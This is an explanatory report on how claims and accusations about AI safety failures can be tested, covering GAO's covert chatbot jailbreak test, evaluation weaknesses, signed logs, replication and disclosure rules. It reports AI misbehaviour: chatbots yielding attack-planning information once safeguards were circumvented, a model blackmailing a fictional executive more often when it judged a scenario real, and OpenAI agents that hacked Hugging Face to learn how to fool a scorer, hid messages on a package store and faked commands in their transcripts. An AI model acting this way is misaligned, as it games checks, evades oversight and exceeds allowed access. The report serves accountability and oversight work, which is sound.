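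Two failures could look identical in a news story, but how much each should change anyone's mind depends on how many attempts it took. Suppose an insurer is 90 per cent confident that a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, and sees a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 100. If strangers make 100,000 attempts and a screenshot of a failure emerges, the insurer's confidence should stay at 90 per cent, because a failure was bound to appear either way. If an evaluator makes 50 attempts, chosen beforehand, and sees at least one failure, the insurer's confidence should drop to about 53 per cent.

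### Wording a safety claim

"Our model does not help people build bombs" becomes false as soon as one person gets help. A developer could instead publish something like this:

> In March, version 4.1 with its standard filters gave usable instructions in 1 of 3,000 attempts drawn from a fixed list. We are 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for attempts like these is below 1 in 500. We will withdraw this claim if an outside evaluator repeats the test and finds 12 or more failures.

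One screenshot of a failure doesn't contradict this statement, but a repeat of the test could. At a true rate of 1 in 500, a repeat would produce about six failures on average, and 12 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so the developer has told its critics in advance what result would count against it.

Careful wording becomes evasive when no result could count against it. For example, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others have found that nobody can make an AI system completely secure. That is true and worth telling customers before they buy, but it is useless as a reply to a particular failure because a developer with terrible safeguards could say it too.

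The conditions can also be so narrow that the claim is no guide to real use. If the fixed list contains only crude requests that any model would refuse, the 1 in 500 figure may be accurate, but an insurer can learn very little from it about the risk from a patient attacker.

A failure rate may be the wrong kind of claim for the worst harms. At 1 failure in 500, a million attempts would produce 2,000 failures. That might be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if each is a working recipe for a nerve agent. People worried about nerve agents want to know how much time and skill it takes to get one complete recipe. A developer that answers with a low failure rate per attempt is avoiding that question.

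### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of the four most popular chatbots in the United States and tried to get plans for attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The companies did not know about the test. GAO finished the report in October and made it public on 18 November.

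The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to be tested on a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two on an attack on the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common but did not publish. They had decided beforehand to stop testing a chatbot once it gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four chatbots gave them such information in less than 12 working hours.

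To check the plans, GAO then consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and visited some of the suggested places. It built nothing and could not safely verify every step. GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, without predicting whether the attack would succeed. The plans also contained mistakes. One chatbot proposed a convention centre on a date when it had no event.

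GAO tested each chatbot only once. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written article from The Stochastic Parrot, reports GAO's caution that the sample was not statistically significant. For any one chatbot, one success in one test is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. But if all four chatbots were equally hard to get past and the tests were independent, a success rate below 47 per cent would produce four successes in four tests less than 5 per cent of the time. The four successes together are therefore fairly good evidence that people as persistent as these investigators would often have succeeded that spring.

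GAO's report can't show which chatbot was safest, because the chatbots had different tasks and GAO labelled them A to D without revealing which was which. Anthropic's objection to comparing the models, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), was right. A competitor that used the report to advertise its model as safer would be making that up. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it applies particular moderation policies to paying American users, so Grok's result may not hold for other accounts.

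OpenAI's reply shows that the failure rate depends on what counts as one attempt. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, a pass rate above 99 per cent. GAO counted the whole exercise as one test, which ChatGPT failed. These results are consistent, because if every response had an independent 3 in 325 chance of falling short, 325 responses would include at least one bad one about 95 per cent of the time. This is only a rough estimate, since responses in a conversation affect one another. Even so, a developer that reports failures per response should also report them per determined user.

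News coverage had the same difficulty with the word "failed". GAO's written report describes safeguards that activated and were then circumvented by investigators, while Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who oversees its AI work, said they "didn't work". Both descriptions are accurate. Walsh told FedScoop that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed a third of the answers as harmless and another third as refusals, with others redirecting the user to something less harmful. A developer could quote those proportions to make the test sound like a success.

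GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information was not new but attributes the danger to how quickly the chatbots assembled it, in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO's summary mentions no comparison group that attempted the same plans without a chatbot, so the time saved is uncertain.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, announced hearings the day it came out (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). All four companies responded that their products had improved since the spring. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it by repeating GAO's test, because GAO withheld the prompts, for good reason, and the companies have changed the models.

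### Weak points in the test itself

Evaluators also keep test questions secret because developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new school maths questions to match a well-known public set, and some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new ones. But when questions are secret, readers have to trust whoever holds them. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and answers. OpenAI said it had not trained on them. Few people outside the two organisations could check, and the late disclosure damaged trust in the score more than the funding would have if Epoch had announced it at the start.

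A critic may also show that the tested model is not the one people use. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, on the Arena leaderboard, where it ranked second. The model Meta released ranked far lower. Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering, even about harmful ideas. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

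Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of agentic misalignment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was probably a test. The belief may not have caused the difference, but if it did, an evaluation that the model always recognised would understate the problem about eightfold. Critics could use this to dismiss any reassuring result, and evaluators have no complete answer. Covert tests like GAO's help because the prompts come from accounts that look ordinary and the developer cannot prepare.

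People can build this fault in on purpose, as Volkswagen did. Until 2015, its diesel cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls for it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

Only insiders can reproduce many of the most important AI safety results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its spring finding that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR relied on unreleased models and private information about how the companies use them. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails. Such access makes for better tests, but people who think METR is alarmist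 or the institute is too lenient cannot rerun them.

Finally, the record of what a model did may be false. Anyone can fake a conversation in an image editor, and forgeries can also turn up in a developer's own records. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondhand summary, reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed. At that rate, a random sample of 20 transcripts would have a 77 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

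### Registering the test plan in advance

An evaluator can answer the charge of picking convenient results by filing a plan before testing with an outside registry that records the date. The plan should name the model version, the number of attempts, the scoring method, when testing will stop, and which result would count as a failure. If the prompts are sensitive, the registry can keep them private and publish the rest of the plan.

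Unless a test plan is set in advance, a rival can make a sound model look bad by running 20 tests and publishing only the failures. If each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

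A registered plan can still produce a misleading test if it is too rigid. All four chatbots GAO tested would have passed if its investigators had committed to using only their prewritten prompts. When testing resistance to attack, it is better to fix the time limit and the scoring and let the testers choose their prompts as they go.

An evaluator could also run the test privately and register the plan only after seeing the result. A developer can prevent this by withholding access to the model until the plan is registered. If an evaluator registers ten plans but publishes only two reports, readers of a public registry can at least ask about the other eight.

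### Publishing a hash of the results

Somebody might change the results between the end of a test and publication. A developer may press the evaluator to soften a figure, or a critic may claim that the developer did so. A cryptographic hash lets the evaluator show that the file it publishes is the same one it had at an earlier date.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to an unknown file. The procedure has four steps:

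1. The evaluator finishes the results file and adds a long random number to it.
2. It computes the hash and posts it somewhere public and dated, without the file.
3. When it is ready to publish, it releases the file with the random number.
4. Any reader can compute the hash of that file and compare it with the one posted earlier.

The random number stops traders from guessing the result. If the file contained only "pass" or "fail", a trader could hash both words, see which one matched, and bet on the result before publication.

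Redacting even one sentence changes the hash of the whole file, so the redacted report no longer matches the original hash. To avoid this, the evaluator can hash each paragraph separately, each with its own random number, and post the full list of hashes. If Anthropic later redacted 12 paragraphs of a METR report, readers could confirm that exactly 12 were missing and the others were unchanged, though they wouldn't know what the missing paragraphs said.

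A hash can't prove that the results were true when the evaluator recorded them. An evaluator could also post hashes of two contradictory files and later reveal only the convenient one, so readers should check that it posted only one per test. Hashes offer limited help against someone who steals records and leaks altered copies. The victim can prove that a genuine record is genuine, but it usually has to release the original to prove that a leaked copy is false. Even if the World Anti-Doping Agency had hashed all its athletes' medical records, it would have had to choose between releasing the originals and leaving altered copies unrefuted.

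### Signing the transcripts

A digital signature shows who produced a record and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures and publishes a matching key that can only check them. An AI developer's server could create a record of each exchange, containing the prompt, the answer, the exact model version, the settings and the time. It would add the hash of the previous record and sign the result. If someone then removed an exchange from the middle of a conversation, the hash in the next record would no longer match the record before it.

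Signatures like these would make most faked screenshots easy to reject. A short seller who published a shocking conversation without a valid signature would have to explain why it was missing. Signatures would also protect honest accusers. After GAO's test, two of the companies deleted parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. An ordinary user in that position might have lost the only proof, but with a signed copy on their own computer, they wouldn't depend on the company to keep one.

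For this to work, the server must sign every answer automatically, before anyone knows which ones will be embarrassing, because a company that signs only on request can refuse. The server must also write the log. If an AI agent can write to its own log, a signature added afterwards will authenticate whatever the agent wrote, true or false.

A signed log cannot prove that the right test was run. A developer could sign 3,000 genuine transcripts of its model refusing requests that no real attacker would make. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the three incidents it disclosed in July to an outside organisation's misconfigured test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet. Signed logs of those tests would have been authentic even though the evaluators had not meant to run the tests that way.

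An accuser can likewise publish one signed failure and leave out 1,999 signed refusals. The signature proves that the failure happened, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made, so a test plan registered in advance is still necessary.

### Keeping old versions and testing them again

Developers often respond to an accusation by saying, truthfully, that they have changed the model since then, which can end the argument before anyone finds out whether the accusation was right. To prevent this, a developer can keep a copy of each version it releases, along with the filters, hidden instructions and tools in use, and publish a hash of the files on the day of release. An evaluator can then run the disputed test on both the old version and the current one. If only the old version fails, the accusation was right about that version, and the developer was right that the model has changed.

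Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and they are the hardest part to replace. But weights alone would not reproduce the product GAO tested, because the filters matter as much, and companies may change those every week. Old versions with known flaws are also attractive to thieves, so a developer has a legitimate reason to restrict who can use them.

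The hash from the release date stops the developer from substituting a better-behaved copy later, but it can't rule out that customers were getting a different model all along. To check that, an evaluator would need to compare signed answers from ordinary customers' accounts with answers from the stored copy.

A second evaluator can then repeat the work, which is the only remedy of the five that directly tests whether the first result was correct. Repeating the work can catch invented data, scoring errors and luck, provided the first evaluator recorded its method and the developer grants the same access again.

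Honest replications will often disagree a little, which gives critics another way to attack the results. Suppose one evaluator finds 5 failures in 1,000 attempts and a second finds 12. If the true rate were the same in both tests, the 17 failures would split at least this unevenly about 14 per cent of the time, but a headline could still report that the failure rate had more than doubled. The evaluators should agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a contradiction, and publish both sets of results whatever the outcome.

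A second evaluator from the same circle may share the first one's blind spots. Skill also matters more here than in most laboratory work. A second team that fails to get past a safeguard the first team defeated may be worse at attacking models. Its failure is weak evidence that the attack never worked, unless the team followed the same steps on the same version.

### Protecting evaluators from theft and tampering

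These records are only as secure as the computers that hold them. The two attacks on METR in 2026 caused limited damage, but METR called them near-misses, and its account shows how they could have gone further.

The intruder who used up METR's donated computing credits in March got in through one researcher's personal server. The researcher was running a largely AI-written application there, protected by a Google login. A fault in the code silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the public for several days. The intruder asked an AI agent on the server for its access key, got it, and installed another key so they could return. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally involve heavy use and strange error messages. The access key also had no spending limit.

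The server's login failed, but METR's internal barriers kept the researcher from reaching confidential data. METR's outside security consultants found no compromise beyond the stolen key.

In May the attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. A flaw in METR's transcript viewer would have let them read data but not change it. METR took the viewer offline along with the other services, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. It later paid a reward to the researcher who reported the flaw.

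METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, the less demanding kind, which covers the design of an organisation's security at one point in time. It gives METR's partners some assurance, but it would not have revealed a server that one researcher had set up privately. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping its access keys on outside machines, and now reviews applications before researchers make them public.

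Altered results could harm an evaluator more than stolen transcripts could. An intruder with lasting access to a server that stored METR's test scores could change a few before publication, and METR would publish the false figures under its own name. If a critic then proved them wrong, people who rely on METR would have good reason to doubt its other reports too. METR could detect such a change by posting a hash of the raw results as soon as each test ended and checking the results against it before publication.

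Signing keys need even stricter protection, because someone who stole one could produce false transcripts that passed every check. The evaluator or developer should keep the key in a separate device that signs records without revealing the key, and have an outside service log the time of each signature. If the key were stolen, anyone relying on the records could reject those signed after the theft and still accept the earlier ones.

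## How long it takes to settle an accusation

A trader who shorted St. Jude Medical before Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016 could have closed the position at the next day's low, 136 days before the US regulator confirmed the flaws. At an illustrative borrowing fee of 3 per cent a year, holding a $50 million short position until then would have cost about $4,000 a day, or more than $550,000 in total. An accuser whose claims are true therefore has almost as much reason to close early as one who made them up.

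| Accusation or question | Made public | Settled | Who settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Swiss laboratory found BZ in the Salisbury samples | 14 April 2018 | 18 April 2018 | The OPCW, which explained its control sample | 4 days |
| Unknown AI agents broke into Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI, which admitted the agents were its own | 5 days |
| AMD's processors have 13 flaws | 13 March 2018 | About 20 March 2018 | AMD, which confirmed them | About a week |
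| How and why did OpenAI's agents attack? | 21 July 2026 | 26 August 2026, in part | OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research | 36 days |
| Hackers can get into St. Jude's heart devices | 25 August 2016 | 9 January 2017 | The FDA | 137 days |
| Wirecard's accounts contain forgeries | 30 January 2019 | 22 June 2020 | Wirecard, after two banks disowned its documents | 509 days |
| Delve's security reports are fraudulent | December 2025 | Not settled by early December 2026 | Nobody | About a year so far |

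AMD and OpenAI settled the main question within a week by confessing. A falsely accused company can't do that and has to show that something did not happen, often with evidence it would rather keep secret. The OPCW did this in four days because it had prepared the disputed sample itself and could explain it in a few sentences. Seven disputes are too few to give a typical time, but only two took less than a week, and a trader using same-day options would have exited before either was settled.

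### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the attack itself, with a security system that uses a language model to sort alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a swarm of AI agents that had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. The company did not know which model ran the agents, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Neither turned out to be the main culprit. For five days, a short seller could have blamed almost any listed AI company, and no one could have disproved it.

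OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies connected the cases within a day of comparing their evidence.

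OpenAI had missed earlier chances. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July the agents found another way in.

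Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, even after the public admission, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the investigation was still going on.

### What METR could see and publish

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the records.

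The investigating team could not question the unreleased model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the first message boards in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so it could not settle the accusation most damaging to OpenAI, that its staff had seen the warnings and carried on.

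OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the team publish 30 of them, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team could describe the terms of its access, and it told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions beyond what the text noted. The team did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no role in checking it.

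About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI originally reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers anyway. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

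Some agents also learned to fake the commands recorded in their transcripts. All the fakes the team found were small, obvious tests. Agents that hack a company to get better at faking evidence are arguably more worrying than agents that hack it for exam answers, so an evaluator trying to protect OpenAI would have had little reason to make that correction.

A faster report would have been worse. On the first visit the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others, but until the third visit the team thought it was the name of a stage in the agents' projects.

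The team kept to its schedule by having GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made mistakes, may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and could have lied without their noticing. A critic could fairly quote that warning against any finding that rests only on the model's summaries, but it is much weaker against the passages the researchers read themselves.

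Most of the reaction concerned the agents rather than the terms of the investigation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents had built an organisation and sacrificed their own members. Platformer described alarmed messages spreading within hours, and noted that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents and contained far less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account.

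### Where the 36 days went

OpenAI and the outside team agreed terms eight days after the admission. The team's visits spanned 18 days, though it was on site for only six of them, and publication took ten more days. The team went back twice, to clear up questions about the data and to work with a fuller set of transcripts, which only OpenAI could provide. OpenAI then had to review the text for secrets.

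The team said OpenAI cooperated well, so 36 days may be close to the best outsiders can expect for an incident this complicated. A reluctant developer could lengthen every stage without refusing anything, by negotiating over confidentiality or handing over records slowly. Replacing the investigators would also be hard, since few people outside the leading companies have experience with this kind of evidence.

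The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, admit that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions. A public investigator with legal powers would not have had this worry, because it would not need a developer's invitation.

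No such investigator exists for AI. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, compared the OpenAI case with plane crashes and chemical explosions, after which government investigators can compel evidence. They argued that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine what OpenAI did. The FDA had both in the St. Jude case and still took more than four months. Legal authority therefore makes an answer more final, but not necessarily quick.

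### Deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, Brookings reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

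The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical incident under California law. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and nobody reported either. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have spent more than 15 days arguing over whether the attack met that condition.

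Even if the attack had counted as a reportable incident, neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline would have made OpenAI announce it earlier, because OpenAI went public one day after it connected the two cases. If the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July had been reportable, the 72-hour deadline might have helped, because it would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

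Incident reports to the state don't tell the public much, because California exempts them from its public records law, according to the statute text on CounselStack. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names. An investor can't use the reports or the summary to assess an accusation within days of reading it.

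*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven basic choices in designing such a system. Confidential reports suit a government that wants companies to be frank about their failures, but settling a public dispute requires at least a short public notice. The government could confirm that it had received a report about a named incident and release the details later, although the confirmation alone could cause panic over a minor fault.

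Both states also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York defines such a risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rule makes a developer's denial somewhat more believable, because lying could bring a penalty. But California excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer that calls a true accusation "absolutely untrue", as St. Jude did, might be excused if it had not yet checked. Because of the rule, a developer's lawyers may also advise it to say nothing for the first few days.

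SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't apply to accusers, so a short seller who lies about a model may break securities law but not either of these laws. Companies and customers can't sue under the RAISE Act because, as IRMI explains, the attorney general enforces it.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. It had promised one after confirming its part in an incident involving AI agents on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

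Under OpenAI's new system for disclosing safety incidents, any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving other companies, go on a slower track. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security concerns can delay the details.

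Six business days would be a great improvement on the months most disputes in the table lasted. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go on the slow track, and those are the cases most likely to attract short sellers and lawsuits. OpenAI's staff also choose the track, and an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders, who, according to Reuters, had kept quiet about the wiki. A deadline also can't help with behaviour that nobody has noticed or flagged. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour observed over the previous six months, although Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025.

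OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. A week earlier, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists incident reporting and independent assessment among the company's proposals. A law could set a maximum time for the slow track and let an outside body decide which cases belong on it.

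### Warning the developer first

Security researchers normally warn a developer privately before publishing a flaw, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The warning gives the developer time to prepare an accurate answer as well as a fix. Muddy Waters skipped this step. OpenAI gave JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, such a warning on 6 July.

But any notice period delays a true accusation, and a developer can use it to stall. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' products, lets OpenAI publish without permission if the other company doesn't respond or is unlikely to act, or if attackers are already using the flaw. An outsider who finds a fault in one of OpenAI's models should have the same freedom. No single procedure currently covers such faults. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* promises to try to acknowledge security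 reports within three business days, but it excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels for those.

Security researchers often give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which is longer than many AI fixes need. A developer can change a filter in days, so two weeks might be enough for most jailbreaks. If the accusation is that a developer hid a failed test, critics should be free to publish it immediately, because users have no patch to wait for and secrecy protects only the developer. Even with a dangerous jailbreak, critics could announce that it exists and hold back the prompts, as Muddy Waters held back the technical details of the flaws in St. Jude's devices.

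### Letting evaluators correct the record

METR may know within an hour that someone has misquoted its findings but need the developer's permission to explain the error. Their contract could let METR publish a short correction within two working days without that permission. To protect secrets, they could agree on the possible wordings in advance: the evidence METR saw supports the statement, contradicts it, or doesn't address it.

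This right would have to cover the developer's statements too. KPMG's report corrected Wirecard's misleading account of its findings within days, but an evaluator whose report is awaiting redaction might have to stay silent for weeks.

An evaluator's correction could silence a true accusation if people mistook "our evaluation doesn't address this" for a denial. The evaluator would often have no other honest answer to a new accusation, since it may never have examined the system in question. It should therefore also state what it did examine and on what dates. The evaluator should choose which statements to correct, because otherwise the developer could request corrections only when they would make it look good.

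### A standing panel for rapid retests

Much of the delay after the Hugging Face attack came before and between the visits. A standing panel of evaluators could sign confidentiality agreements in advance, have accounts ready on each developer's systems, and start work the day after an accusation. It could aim to publish a first result within five working days.

Such a panel would be best at testing precise accusations. Suppose a customer thinks an accusation has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that the model never fails if the accusation is invented. If the accuser supplies prompts that supposedly cause a failure one time in ten, 50 attempts without a failure should lower the customer's confidence in the accusation to about 0.5 per cent. If the accuser alleges one failure in 1,000 attempts, 300 attempts without a failure should lower it only to about 43 per cent. A hurried panel that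 reported "not reproduced" in both cases would treat the second accuser unfairly.

The panel should therefore publish the number of attempts and the failure rate those attempts could rule out. It should not stop anyone from publishing before the panel finishes, or treat an accusation it can't test as false. A whistleblower may know that a developer hid a bad result but not have the prompts to reproduce it. Retesting can't settle that accusation, so it needs an investigator who can read internal messages.

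Demand could easily overwhelm a small panel. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reports that the two companies were reviewing that many cases in September. The panel could prioritize accusations with a recorded method and a possible effect on many users. Someone running a discrediting campaign might still flood it with plausible complaints, which could delay the review of a true one.

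### Trading halts

American exchanges pause trading in a share for a few minutes when its price moves too fast, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in it for up to ten trading days. That might be enough time for a rapid retest, but the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took more than twice as long.

A trading halt would trap shareholders who believed a true accusation and wanted to sell, while the accuser could keep speaking. It would also make honest research less profitable and let anyone who could write an alarming report freeze trading in a company's shares. Germany's ban on shorting Wirecard, a milder measure than a halt, helped keep up the share price of a fraudulent company.

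Short pauses for news do less harm, but they mainly give the accused company time to issue a statement. Investors who bought St. Jude's shares after the 2016 halt because they trusted the company's statement had worse information despite the extra time. A regulator that halts trading over an AI safety accusation should at least require the developer to say whether it has rerun the disputed test and, if so, on which version of the model.
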